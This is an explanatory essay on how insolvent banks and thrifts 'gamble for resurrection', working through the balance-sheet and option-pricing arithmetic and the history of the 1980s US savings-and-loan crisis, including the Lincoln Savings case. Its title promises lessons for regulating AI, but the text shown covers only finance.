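# Gambling for resurrection in finance: insolvent banks, rogue traders and what their regulation offers for AI

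## What is gambling for resurrection, and why can a losing bet pay?

Gambling for resurrection is a strategy that economists attribute to banks and other firms that are insolvent or close to it. The firm takes a bet that loses money on average, because only a large win can make it solvent again and someone else bears most of the loss if the bet fails. Economists developed the idea mainly for banking, and its best-known application is to the collapse of hundreds of American savings institutions in the 1980s. They have since applied it to insolvent banks that governments keep open, and the same reasoning fits traders who hide their losses from their employers. An owner who breaks no law and calculates correctly can still prefer such a bet because of how a balance sheet divides gains and losses.

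### A bank's balance sheet

Suppose a bank holds loans and bonds worth 110 and owes its depositors 100. The difference of 10 is its net worth, also called equity or capital. This is the owners' stake, the amount they would keep if the bank sold everything and repaid its depositors. Now suppose some borrowers default, and the loans and bonds fall in value to 90. The bank owes more than its assets are worth, so it is insolvent even if its accounts don't show the loss. Often they don't, because a bank may carry a loan at its original value long after the borrower has lost the means to repay. An insolvent bank can keep operating and meeting withdrawals for years as long as new deposits keep coming in.

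Limited liability means the owners can lose what they invested but need not pay the firm's remaining debts, so they do not cover the missing 10. Without deposit insurance, the depositors would bear that loss. Most rich countries have such insurance, a government-backed promise to repay depositors, up to a limit, if their bank fails. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) provides it. The loss therefore falls on the insurer, and ultimately on other banks or the taxpayer.

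Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. A driver with full insurance, for example, may park less carefully. Risk-shifting is a form of moral hazard in which a firm's owners make its assets riskier to gain at the expense of its creditors or insurers. Gambling for resurrection is the most extreme form of risk-shifting, undertaken by owners who have little or nothing left to lose.

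### The name

"Resurrection" treats insolvency as a kind of death. It is unclear who first used the phrase, but it was common by the early 1990s. *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) lists "gambling on resurrection" among several names for the strategy, along with "heads I win, tails I break even" and "fourth-quarter football". Akerlof and Romer thought the owners of the worst savings institutions were instead bankrupting them on purpose, by paying themselves more than the institutions were worth.

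Writers on this subject often use sporting images, since a team that is losing with a minute to play has good reason to try a pass that will probably fail. Edward Kane, an American economist who studied failing banks for decades, compared gambles for resurrection to "Hail-Mary passes" in *Europe's Zombie Megabanks and the Differential Regulatory Arrangements*. He also did much to popularize the image of the undead bank. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, described American savings institutions as split into "the living and the living dead", and blamed Congress and the deposit insurer for letting the dead ones keep operating.

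The phrase also spread to political science, where George Downs and David Rocke used it in 1994 for leaders who prolong a losing war. In banking, the idea became close to received wisdom. Xavier Freixas, Jean-Charles Rochet and Bruno Parigi wrote in 2004 that it was a well-acknowledged fact that banks in distress typically gamble for resurrection. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) quotes that passage to dispute it. Simple arithmetic shows that distressed banks can have a reason to gamble, though whether they do is an empirical question.

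### A bet that destroys 14 and earns the owners 8

The bank in our example has assets of 90 and deposits of 100. Suppose a supervisor will close it at the end of the year. If the managers do nothing, the owners get nothing and the insurer loses 10. Someone then offers the bank a bet that adds 50 to its assets with probability 0.2 and subtracts 30 with probability 0.8. On average the bet changes the assets by 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 30 = −14, so nobody spending their own money would take it for the return.

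| | Bank's assets | Owners receive | Insurer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Bet wins (probability 0.2) | 140 | 40 | 0 |
| Bet fails (probability 0.8) | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Average with the bet | 76 | 8 | 32 |

If the bet wins, the bank repays its depositors and the owners keep 40. If it fails, the owners get nothing, just as they would have without the bet. Their expected receipts rise from 0 to 0.2 × 40 = 8, while the insurer's expected loss rises from 10 to 0.8 × 40 = 32. Depositors receive 100 in every row, so they have no reason to care. On average, the bet costs the insurer an extra 22, of which 8 goes to the owners and 14 is lost.

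It would be comforting if the problem began only once a bank had become insolvent, because supervisors could then wait for that moment and step in. The same bet is attractive well before it. Let the bank's net worth be N, keep deposits at 100, and suppose N lies between 0 and 30. Without the bet the owners have N. With it they have N + 50 one time in five and nothing otherwise, since a loss of 30 wipes them out. They gain from the bet whenever

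0.2 × (N + 50) > N,

which works out as N < 12.5.

| Net worth before the bet | Owners, no bet | Owners' average with the bet | Insurer's average loss with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 20 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 14 |
| 20 | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| 30 | 30 | 16 | 0 |

If the owners of a solvent bank have a stake of 5, taking a bet that will probably destroy the bank more than doubles their expected receipts. With a stake of 12.5 they are indifferent, and the bet's expected loss of 14 falls entirely on the insurer. With a stake of 30 they would bear any loss in full, so the bet lowers their expected receipts by the full 14.

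The inequality does not include the 30 that the bank stands to lose. If a bet adds G with probability p and otherwise takes more than the owners have, they want it whenever their stake is below pG/(1 − p), which here is 0.2 × 50 / 0.8 = 12.5. If the bet subtracted 60 instead of 30, it would destroy 38 on average rather than 14, but the same owners would want it, because they count the possible gain in full and the possible loss only up to their own stake.

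The threshold of 12.5 is about 11 per cent of assets. According to Ben-David and colleagues, the median American bank had equity of 8.3 per cent of assets in 1985–1994 and 10.1 per cent in 2005–2014, so on these numbers the typical bank would have been below the threshold in both decades. But the threshold also depends on the bet. Few assets open to a bank can gain 50 on a balance sheet of 100 at once, and a smaller bet that adds 10 with probability 0.2 attracts only owners whose net worth is below 2.5. The example also leaves out the future profits that owners lose if their bank closes, which give them another reason not to gamble. Even with these qualifications, the temptation to gamble starts while the owners' stake is still positive and grows as that stake shrinks.

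In the table, the gain from betting is largest at zero net worth, where it is 10, and falls to 8 at a net worth of −10. This is consistent with Kane's argument that the managers of a zombie bank behave worse as its insolvency deepens, because the bank's alternatives to betting also become less valuable to its owners. A sound loan that earns a certain profit of 2 is worth 2 to owners whose net worth is 5, but nothing to owners at −10, because the profit only reduces the insurer's loss. Kane argues that the thin margins on prudent lending offer little chance of restoring solvency, so managers turn to deals with a poor average return and a small chance of an enormous one. Even a win of 50 could not save a bank at −60, so it would need a riskier bet with a bigger possible win.

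### Equity as an option on the bank

Write A for the value of the assets when the debts fall due and D for the debt. The owners receive

max(A − D, 0),

that is, whatever is left after the debt, or zero if nothing is left. The insurer pays max(D − A, 0), the shortfall if there is one.

Financial economists already knew the owners' formula from call options. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price, called the exercise price. The holder of a call on a share at 100 makes 40 if the share reaches 140, and lets the option lapse if the share falls to 60. John Krainer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, explained in *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics* (1998) that company stock amounts to a call option on the firm's assets, with the face value of the debt as the exercise price. It is as if the creditors hold the firm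 until the owners buy it back by repaying the debt. If the assets are worth less than the debt, the owners walk away.

Robert Merton, who shared that prize, used the parallel in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974) to price a company's debt from the price of its equity. In *Model Mind* (2004), an interview with CFA Magazine, he described the structures of equity in an indebted firm and of a call option as "isomorphic", meaning that they have the same form.

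The parallel with an option matters because risk raises an option's price. If a bank has assets and deposits both worth exactly 100, and the assets' value doesn't change, the owners get 0. If the assets are equally likely to rise or fall by 10, the owners get 10 half the time and 0 the other half, or 5 on average. If the swing is 30, they get 15 on average. The average value of the assets is 100 in every case. The owners gain from the wider spread because they keep any value above 100, while their payoff can't fall below zero however far the assets drop.

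Deposit insurance works like a put option, which gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price and so pays out when the price falls. Merton (1977), in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees*, applied option pricing theory to such guarantees. McCulloch (1978), in *Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries*, set out the reasoning for banks. Insurance in effect entitles the bank to sell its assets to the insurer for the value of its deposits. While the assets are worth more than that, the shareholders will make up any shortfall in capital. Once the assets are worth less, the shareholders will prefer to abandon the bank to the insurer, if we leave aside the value of its charter and customers.

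The discovery behind the prize was that such a put can be valued without knowing how likely the bad outcome is. In Krainer's illustration, a share costs $20 today and will be worth either $25 or $15 next period, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. A put allows its holder to sell the share for $18, so it pays nothing if the share rises and $3 if it falls. Someone who buys three shares and ten puts ends up with $75 either way: three shares at $25, or three shares at $15 plus ten payments of $3. A certain $75 next period is worth $71.43 now. The three shares cost $60, so the ten puts must together be worth $11.43, or $1.14 each. If the swing doubles, so that the share goes to $30 or $10, the same reasoning with two shares and five puts gives a price of $3.43 per put. The put's value has tripled, although the share still costs $20.

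A bank that makes its assets riskier increases the value of its deposit insurance. When McCulloch wrote, every American bank paid a premium that did not depend on its risks, so the bank gained this extra value at the insurer's expense. He also showed that the fair premium falls as the bank's capital rises, because shareholders then absorb more of any loss before the insurer does.

McCulloch objected to the assumption in Merton's formula that asset values move without jumps and follow a bell-shaped distribution (on a logarithmic scale). Real prices make large, sudden moves far more often than this assumption implies. If values moved without jumps, a supervisor who watched a bank continuously could always close it the moment its net worth hit zero, and the insurer would never pay. But a jump can take a bank from solvent to deeply insolvent before anyone can act, so McCulloch argued that the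 standard assumption greatly understates the value of the insurance.

The call option that bank owners get from limited liability already includes the value of the put option from deposit insurance, so the two are not separate subsidies. Fegatelli (2010), in *The Misconception of the Option Value of Deposit Insurance*, warned against counting both and traced some mistaken conclusions about capital rules to that error. In the worked example, the bank's assets with the bet average 76 against deposits of 100, so owners who had to cover every shortfall would expect −24. The insurer takes over expected losses of 32, and −24 + 32 = 8, which is the value of the owners' equity. Without insurance, depositors would bear those losses.

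### Why lenders object and insured depositors do not

Any company with debts and limited liability, not just a bank, gives its owners the same option. Yet most companies manage to borrow, and most do not risk the whole firm each time they have a bad year. *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the classic explanation. Jensen and Meckling observed that nobody will lend $100,000,000 to a business in which the entrepreneur has put $10,000, because the owner would have every reason to chase projects with a tiny chance of a huge payoff. They compared it to playing poker with borrowed money when one's own liability is limited to a very small stake.

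Their formal argument has an owner choosing between two projects. Both cost the same and have the same total value, but project 2 is riskier. The owner promises lenders the safe project 1, sells them bonds at a price that reflects the promise, and then switches. The equity rises in value, the bonds fall by the same amount, and the owner has taken money from the lenders without creating any. The switch can pay even if project 2 is worth less in total. Write S for the value of the equity, B for the value of the debt and V for the value of the whole firm under each project. Then

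S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂).

The owners' gain equals the lenders' loss minus the loss to the firm as a whole. In the insolvent bank example, the depositors' and insurer's combined claim on the bank's assets falls from 90 to an average of 68, a loss of 22. The assets fall by 14, so the owners gain 22 − 14 = 8. Jensen and Meckling cautioned that the option formulas take the total value of the firm as given, while behaviour of this kind changes it. The formulas are therefore a good guide to who gains but are less reliable about how much.

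Lenders, however, can anticipate this. Suppose an owner puts in 10 and borrows 100, and can then choose a fair bet that raises or lowers the assets of 110 by 20 with equal chances. A naive lender who asks for 100 back (ignoring ordinary interest) receives 100 half the time and 90 the other half, and so loses 5 on average to the owner. A lender who expects the bet asks for 110 and receives either 110 or 90, which averages 100. The owner's expected share is then the 10 he put in, so he gains nothing from being able to take the bet.

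This is why Jensen and Meckling argued that no wealth is transferred when lenders foresee what the owner will do. The owner bears the cost of bad projects through worse borrowing terms. But an owner who owes 110 and has assets of 110 gets nothing by playing safe, so the higher price of the loan makes him certain to take the bet it was meant to cover. If the bet is as wasteful as the one that adds 50 or subtracts 30, no price is high enough. A bank with assets of 105 that takes that bet has assets of 91 on average, so a lender who put in 100 cannot get 100 back on average, whatever the contract promises.

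So lenders also write covenants into loan contracts that limit dividends, restrict further borrowing or require the firm to keep a cushion of working capital. They ask for collateral and audited accounts. Owners have a reason to agree when these restrictions cost them less than a higher interest rate would. Complete protection is impractical because the contract would have to cover almost every business decision. Jensen and Meckling thought lenders would more or less have to run the firm themselves. If a debtor misses a payment, its creditors can take it to a bankruptcy court, which limits how long it can gamble with their money.

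Eugene Fama and Merton Miller's 1972 textbook gave a numerical example of the same conflict between shareholders and lenders. They thought it was probably unimportant in practice because good investments usually benefit both groups. Jensen and Meckling correctly replied that its importance was an empirical question. For ordinary companies, Fama and Miller's guess is reasonable because lenders have devised ways to protect themselves.

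Insured depositors don't need any of these protections. A depositor whose savings fall within the insured limit gets them back however recklessly the bank invests, so she has no reason to read its accounts or demand a higher rate for the risk. A desperate bank can therefore attract as much insured money as it wants by offering a slightly better rate. It can use that money to repay anyone who withdraws, so it may never miss the payment that would land an ordinary company in court.

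The insurer and the supervisor must do all the work that lenders do elsewhere. In principle they could do it just as well, by charging risky banks more, restricting what those banks hold and closing them early. Akerlof and Romer gave a reason to doubt that they will. Private lenders stop lending on terms that let borrowers exploit them, and those who try to continue soon run out of money. A government can keep to a bad contract for much longer because it can tax.

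### Three reasons to take the same bet

The explanation so far covers owners' financial motives. People who run troubled institutions have other reasons to take long shots, and an observer who sees only the bet can easily mistake the reason for it.

A salaried manager may own few shares or none, and so gain little from the option that limited liability gives to owners. But she will probably lose her job and her reputation if the bank closes. At the bank with assets of 90, doing nothing means certain closure, while the bet gives her a one-in-five chance of still having a job next year. She would want the bet even if the law made shareholders pay every debt in full. The same fear makes her cautious in a bank that is still sound. Ben-David and colleagues list managers' concern for their reputation and their dislike of risk among the forces that push distressed banks towards safety, along with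 covenants, supervisors' intervention and the threat of depositor runs. Akerlof and Romer likewise noticed that some American thrifts, which took savings deposits and lent mainly for home purchase, had many scattered shareholders and managers who wanted to keep their jobs and good names, and owners did not plunder these thrifts.

Another reason is psychological, and it applies equally whether people are risking their own money or an insurer's. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble had the larger expected loss, 3,200, but 92 per cent chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80 per cent preferred the certain 3,000. The choices were hypothetical, but the pattern suggested that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that many will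 take a poor gamble for the chance of getting back to it. Kahneman and Tversky remarked that someone who has not come to terms with a loss may accept bets that he would otherwise refuse.

At an insolvent bank, limited liability, fear for one's job and reluctance to accept a loss all favour the same bet, so a study that finds insolvent banks taking wild risks cannot show which motive is responsible. At healthier banks, the motives can favour different choices. Suppose a bank has a net worth of 5 and can take the earlier bet, which adds 50 one time in five and otherwise subtracts 30. The owners gain from the bet because it raises their expected receipts from 5 to 11. A manager who cares only about her job should refuse it, because the bank survives if she does nothing and fails four times in five if she bets. So if thinly capitalised but solvent banks take more risk when their owners are firmly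 in control than when salaried managers are, limited liability is the likely cause.

If a bank's net worth has dropped from 50 to 20, the bet would reduce its owners' stake to an average of 14, and its manager can keep her job by doing nothing. If someone there takes the bet anyway, the most likely explanation is that they are still judging gains and losses against the original 50. In practice, boards dismiss managers for bad years as well as for failures, so managers can fear dismissal long before net worth reaches zero. This matters most for a trader who has lost a great deal of money inside a large, solvent bank. Limited liability gives the bank's shareholders no reason to want him to double his bets, but he may do so to save his job, because he refuses to accept the loss, or both.

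## How did insolvent American thrifts come to bet insured deposits in the 1980s?

By 1982 hundreds of American thrifts, like the insolvent bank in the worked example, had assets worth less than their deposits. Most had made ordinary home loans to people who repaid them, but lost money because interest rates rose. The gambling came later, after Congress and the thrifts' supervisors let them stay open and use insured deposits for much riskier lending.

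### How safe mortgages made thrifts insolvent

A thrift took savings that depositors could withdraw at short notice and lent the money for 30 years at a fixed rate. England (1992), in *Lessons from the Savings and Loan Debacle*, notes that law and regulation required this, and that thrifts could lend only on property within fifty miles of their home office. The business worked while interest rates were steady. A thrift that lent at 8 per cent and paid depositors 5 per cent had 3 per cent left for its costs and profit. If the rate on deposits then rose to 10 per cent, it lost 2 per cent a year on every old mortgage, even if every borrower paid on time.

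Federal ceilings on deposit rates protected thrifts from this for years. But by 1980 inflation was above 12 per cent and savers were earning about 5.5 per cent, so they moved their money into money market funds, which pooled savings to buy large certificates of deposit with no ceiling on their interest rates. According to England, the assets of these funds grew from $9.5 billion in 1978 to $188.6 billion in 1981. Meanwhile the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had begun to restrict the money supply, and short-term interest rates rose from about 9 per cent in June 1979 to 15 per cent in March 1980. Thrifts had to pay more for deposits or lose them. In 1981 their mortgages earned on average 1 percentage point less than their funds cost, according to Ely's *Savings and Loan Crisis*. The federal government did not let them offer adjustable-rate mortgages until that year.

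The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, the fullest official account, reports that federally insured thrifts lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Their tangible net worth, which excludes goodwill and other intangible assets, fell from 5.3 per cent of assets in 1980 to 0.5 per cent in 1982. At the end of 1982, 415 of the 3,287 thrifts were insolvent on this measure. They held $220 billion of assets, almost a third of the industry's total.

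Even these figures were too favourable, because thrifts' accounts generally valued old mortgages at what the borrowers owed. A buyer would have paid less for a loan at 8 per cent, because new loans earned far more. Ely estimates that, at market prices, the whole industry's net worth in mid-1982 was minus $100 billion, or 15 per cent of its liabilities. But the old mortgages would regain much of their value if interest rates fell, so many officials thought the insolvencies existed only on paper and chose to wait. They also had little money to do anything else. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured thrift deposits as the FDIC insured those of banks, had reserves of $6.3 billion.

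### Lower capital rules and looser accounts

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board (the Bank Board) supervised thrifts and ran their insurer. As thrifts lost their capital, it lowered the minimum they had to hold from 5 per cent of insured deposits to 4 per cent in November 1980 and 3 per cent in January 1982.

A growing thrift needed capital of much less than 3 per cent of its current deposits, because the rule applied to its average deposits over five years. A thrift with deposits of 100 for four years and 300 in the fifth would have an average of 140, so it would need capital of 4.2, or 1.4 per cent of its current deposits. New thrifts also had 20 years to build up to the full requirement. According to the FDIC, someone could start a thrift with $2 million and have $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year.

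The Bank Board also loosened the accounting rules. A thrift that sold old mortgages at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and count the unrecorded part as an asset. The most important change concerned supervisory goodwill, an asset that a thrift recorded when it took over an insolvent thrift. The Bank Board wanted healthy thrifts to make these takeovers so that the insurer would not have to pay for the whole shortfall.

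In an example from the FDIC, an insolvent thrift has deposits of $100,000 and a loan of $100,000 that pays 8 per cent. Because interest rates have risen, the loan is worth only $80,000. A healthy thrift that takes over both for nothing acquires a shortfall of $20,000, which it records as an asset called goodwill. The buyer's reported capital therefore does not fall, although nobody has put in any money.

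The buyer could even report a profit. The borrower still owed $100,000, so the buyer added the $20,000 discount on the loan to its income over the loan's life, usually about ten years. Spread evenly, that was $2,000 a year. The buyer also had to write off the goodwill, and until mid-1982 it had to do so over ten years as well, so the two entries cancelled out. Then the Bank Board allowed up to 40 years, which cut the yearly charge to $500 and left a reported profit of $1,500 a year for the first decade. The buyer would record the other three-quarters of the loss after the income from the discount had ended.

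Goodwill across the industry grew from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up 67 per cent of thrifts' reported capital. Counting goodwill as capital also weakened supervision. The Bank Board based its enforcement actions on reported rather than tangible capital, so a deeply insolvent thrift could still meet the rules.

Waiting did help some thrifts. FindLaw's *The Continuing Cost of the S&L Crisis* describes how goodwill allowed one thrift, Glendale, to merge with another, Broward, and still appear solvent. Interest rates then fell and Glendale became profitable again. The policy was a bet on interest rates that partly succeeded, but it also left insolvent thrifts free to make their own bets.

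### New powers, new owners and weak supervision

Congress passed two laws to help thrifts earn enough to recover. The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 began to remove the ceilings on deposit rates, raised the limit on deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, and gave federally chartered thrifts wider authority to lend for buying land and building on it. The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 added further powers and removed the legal limit on loan size relative to property value. A thrift could now lend a developer the full appraised value of a project that had not been built. Some states went further, and from January 1983 thrifts with a California charter could invest in property without limit.

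England thinks the wider powers were a sensible response, since a thrift that makes more kinds of loans is less exposed to changes in interest rates. But she objects that Congress gave these powers to insolvent thrifts without requiring new capital. Ely observes that risky thrifts paid the same insurance premium as safe ones.

There is more disagreement about the higher insurance limit than about these laws. A federal commission concluded in 1993 that the higher limit had made the problem worse. Ely argues that it made only a slight difference, because a saver with $200,000 could have had full cover under the old limit by opening accounts at five thrifts instead of two. His arithmetic is right. The higher limit made it cheaper to collect large sums, but insolvent thrifts could attract money under either limit because the government insured their deposits.

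The Bank Board also hoped to attract new owners with fresh capital. Until April 1982, a federally chartered thrift that issued stock needed at least 400 shareholders, and no individual could own more than 10 per cent. The Bank Board then dropped these limits and let buyers pay with land or other property instead of cash. Federal and state authorities issued nearly 500 new charters between 1980 and 1986. The new owners included dentists with no banking experience and property developers who could now borrow from their own thrifts.

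Supervision was weak when it was most needed. The Bank Board paid its examiners an average of $24,775 in 1984, compared with $37,900 at the Federal Reserve Board, and thrifts regularly hired away the experienced ones. Its examiners had learned to check whether thrifts followed rules about home loans, not to judge whether a shopping centre was likely to find tenants. Until 1987 they could not make a thrift promptly set money aside for loans that looked likely to fail. In September 1983 the Bank Board moved its south-western office from Little Rock to Dallas, and the number of examinations in that district fell by a third. The number stayed low through 1984 and 1985, when thrifts in Texas were growing at twice the national rate.

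### Growth on insured deposits

Between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, thrifts' total assets grew by 56 per cent, from $686 billion to $1,068 billion, while assets at commercial and savings banks grew by about 24 per cent. Interest rates had fallen, and many traditional thrifts were making money again. But thrifts that were insolvent on the tangible measure still held 35 per cent of the industry's assets in 1983, and the Bank Board let them grow along with the rest.

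England describes the choice facing an honest manager of an insolvent thrift. A thrift whose debts exceed its assets by 10 per cent, and which earns a steady 1 per cent a year on those assets, needs about ten years to become solvent. Riskier loans could restore solvency sooner. When the first investments went bad, many managers raised more deposits and put them into others that promised still higher returns.

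Thrifts could easily raise deposits by advertising a high rate or contacting a deposit broker, who divided customers' money into insured pieces of $100,000 and sent each to whichever institution paid most. Empire Savings, near Dallas, paid about 1 percentage point more than commercial banks for certificates of deposit, as did other fast-growing Texas thrifts. Its assets grew from about $13 million in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983, and it failed in March 1984.

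The interest rates that thrifts paid on deposits are some evidence of gambling. The economists Elijah Brewer and Thomas Mondschean, whose work the FDIC cites, found that in the late 1980s these rates were related to a thrift's capital and risks. This is normal for deposits above the insurance limit, because savers want compensation for the chance of a loss. But Brewer and Mondschean found the same relationship for insured deposits, which carried no such risk, and attributed it to insolvent thrifts bidding for money to gamble with in the hope of resurrection. The bidding also raised costs for healthy rivals. In Texas, even well-capitalised banks and thrifts had to pay at least half a percentage point more to keep their depositors.

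Much of the new money went into loans for the acquisition, development and construction of commercial property. The FDIC considers these loans, and later mortgages on the same buildings, the most likely main cause of thrift failures after 1982. Suppose a developer wanted $1 million for two years at 12 per cent interest, with a 4 per cent fee. The interest would come to $240,000 and the fee to $40,000. The thrift would lend $1.28 million and pay itself the $280,000 out of the loan, so the developer could not miss a payment during those two years.

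The thrift could still count the fee as income immediately. Among the fastest-growing thrifts, loan fees accounted for nearly all net income in 1983 and 1984. So a thrift could hide losses on old loans by making new ones, as long as it kept growing. The developer often gave no personal guarantee, so if the finished building was worth only $900,000, he could default and leave the thrift with a loss of $380,000. He had the same kind of option on the building that the thrift's owners had on the thrift. Some thrifts also took a share in the project, which gave them part of the profit if property prices rose.

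The Bank Board began to react after Empire failed. It barred thrifts with too little capital from growing faster than the interest on their existing deposits, and required others to get approval for growth above 25 per cent a year. In January 1985 it limited direct investments, such as land and shares, to roughly 10 per cent of a thrift's assets unless it gave permission for more. The industry's growth fell from nearly 20 per cent in 1984 to less than 10 per cent in 1985, but by then the thrifts had already made the loans.

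### Lincoln Savings, 1984–1989

Lincoln Savings, a California thrift, is unusually well documented because its owners sued to get it back. They lost, and in *Lincoln Savings & Loan Ass'n v. Wall* Judge Sporkin described what they had done with the thrift.

In February 1984 American Continental Corporation, a Phoenix housebuilder run by Charles Keating, bought Lincoln for $51 million. Lincoln had about $1 billion of assets, mostly home loans in Southern California, and a reported net worth of $34 million, but it was losing money. American Continental had told regulators that it expected Lincoln's officers to stay and its community lending to continue, but it soon replaced them and cut home lending drastically. Lincoln began buying shares, high-yield "junk" bonds and large tracts of undeveloped land.

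The land was a bet on property prices. Seidman, the chairman of the FDIC, told Congress in *Lincoln Savings and Loan Association of California* (1989) that Lincoln acquired most of its holdings in Colorado and Texas in late 1984 and 1985, at the peak of those markets. Examiners reported in March 1986 that it had $1.2 billion in direct investments, about twice what the rules allowed. Seidman's staff later read that report and told him they would have sought an immediate order to stop. But Lincoln stayed open for another three years, and the assets that examiners classified as substandard or worse grew from $47 million in 1986 to $800 million by July 1988.

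Lincoln also sent money to its parent company, American Continental. The Bank Board would not permit dividends, so American Continental used an agreement under which Lincoln paid it a share of reported profits to cover taxes. Lincoln paid $94 million this way for 1984 to 1987, although it owed essentially no tax.

These payments required profits, which Sporkin found Lincoln had fabricated. In March 1987 it sold 1,000 acres outside Phoenix to a company called Wescon for $14 million. The land had cost $3 million, so Lincoln recorded a gain of $11 million and sent 40 per cent of it, or $4.4 million, to American Continental. Wescon had a net worth of $31,000. It paid $3.5 million down, which Sporkin traced back to Lincoln, and never paid the remaining $10.5 million. Lincoln had therefore lost $4.4 million in cash on a sale it had recorded as highly profitable. Ten such sales produced 68 per cent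 of its pre-tax income from 1986 to 1988.

American Continental filed for bankruptcy on 13 April 1989, and the Bank Board took control of Lincoln the next day. Seidman reported that Lincoln's loan book then contained only about $70 million in home mortgages and consumer loans, compared with $1 billion in development loans. Lincoln had another $1 billion invested directly in property. Seidman estimated that it was insolvent by about $800 million, and the Bank Board later put the figure at $631 million. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Final Decision and Order* (1993) estimated the eventual cost to taxpayers at $2.6 billion, or about $50 for every dollar that American Continental had paid for the thrift.

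Lincoln does not fit the simple model of gambling for resurrection. It reported a positive net worth when Keating's company bought it, and Sporkin described what followed as looting. The bets on land and bonds could have made money if prices had risen, but the sham sales took cash out of Lincoln either way. Keating may also have been gambling to save the parent company, American Continental. One of Lincoln's auditors testified that he had told her American Continental would probably have to file for bankruptcy if Lincoln could not record a profit on a later deal. Sporkin could not tell why Lincoln's officials had acted as they did, and economists who have studied the wider crisis disagree about how many thrift owners were gambling and how many were stealing.

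### The property bust and the insurer's insolvency

The property boom ended in the mid-1980s, first in the Southwest, where it had depended on high oil prices. Tax law made the fall worse. Ely explains that a 1981 law had encouraged investors to put up too many commercial buildings, and a 1986 law then reduced the value of those buildings by withdrawing some of the tax advantages. At Vernon Savings in Texas, development loans made up 80 to 85 per cent of the portfolio by 1987, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Texas thrift brought itself down*. When regulators closed Vernon that March, 96 per cent of its loans were delinquent.

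The FDIC's industry-wide figures show how long the insolvent thrifts stayed open and how quickly their insurer then ran out of money.

| End of year | Thrifts' total assets ($bn) | Tangible net worth (% of assets) | Insolvent thrifts | Assets of insolvent thrifts ($bn) | FSLIC reserves ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 604 | 5.3 | 43 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 1982 | 686 | 0.5 | 415 | 220.0 | 6.3 |
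| 1984 | 976 | 0.3 | 695 | 360.2 | 5.6 |
| 1985 | 1,068 | 0.8 | 705 | 358.3 | 4.6 |
| 1986 | 1,162 | 1.2 | 672 | 343.1 | −6.3 |
| 1988 | 1,349 | 1.6 | 508 | 297.3 | −75.0 |

By the end of 1986 the FSLIC was itself insolvent. In 1987 Congress allowed it to borrow up to $10.8 billion, but no more than $3.75 billion in any twelve months. Because it had so little cash, it disposed of 222 thrifts in 1988 mainly by giving buyers promissory notes, guarantees and tax advantages. The FDIC judges that this cost more than paying cash would have.

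In 1989 Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act, which finally provided substantial public money. It abolished the Bank Board and the FSLIC, made the FDIC responsible for insuring thrifts, and set up the Resolution Trust Corporation to deal with those that had failed. It also made thrifts phase out the supervisory goodwill they counted as capital over five years, and some that had relied on it became insolvent as a result. A 1991 law required supervisors to act earlier as a bank's capital fell. The FDIC puts the final cost of the crisis at just over $160 billion, of which federal taxpayers paid $132 billion.

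### From $25 billion to $160 billion

The federal commission of 1993 estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost the FSLIC about $25 billion. This estimate is not directly comparable with the $160 billion figure, so the $135 billion difference between them is not the cost of letting those thrifts gamble.

The lower figure is uncertain because the commission had no appraisals of what the thrifts owned and assumed that the thrifts' liabilities exceeded their tangible assets by 10 per cent. If the true shortfall was 20 per cent, closing the thrifts would have cost about twice as much.

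Part of the difference is interest. An insolvent thrift owes interest on all its deposits but has too few assets to earn it, so the shortfall grows even if the thrift takes no new risks. At 10 per cent a year, a shortfall of $25 billion in early 1983 would have become $49 billion by early 1990. Ely attributes more than half of the losses to compound interest. Interest on the original $25 billion could not account for that much, so his figure must rest on a larger initial loss or include interest on losses that thrifts made after 1983.

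The figures also cover different thrifts. The $25 billion was for those already insolvent at the end of 1982, while the $160 billion includes many that failed later. Lincoln reported a net worth of $34 million in 1984, so it was probably not among the 415. Nearly 300 of the new charters date from 1983 to 1986, so an estimate for early 1983 could not have included any losses at those thrifts. The property bust also hurt lenders that had never been insolvent and had no need to gamble, including commercial banks. Crime played a smaller part than its publicity suggested. Ely puts it at $5 billion, about 3 per cent of the total, and England cites a range of 3 to 10 per cent for fraud.

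Ely argues that there would have been little real waste if the government had closed every insolvent thrift by mid-1983, because those thrifts would not have been around to make bad loans. He is probably right about the thrifts that were insolvent then. But closing them would not have stopped Keating from buying Lincoln in 1984, or other newcomers from starting thrifts with very little capital and growing them on insured deposits.

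## Were the thrift losses caused by gambling, looting or bad luck?

Some of the most expensive failures, Lincoln among them, began at thrifts that did not look insolvent when new owners took over. The usual account of the crisis, in which owners took wild risks because they had already lost everything, fits these cases poorly. Economists have considered two other explanations. One is looting, in which owners paid themselves more than a thrift was worth and left its debts to the insurer. The other is bad luck, in which honest managers lost money because interest rates rose, local property prices collapsed, or they knew too little about the new kinds of lending.

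Gambling, looting and bad luck can each leave a thrift insolvent and its insurer with a bill, so we cannot tell from the size of the losses which explanation is right. But the three explanations predict different behaviour before the failure.

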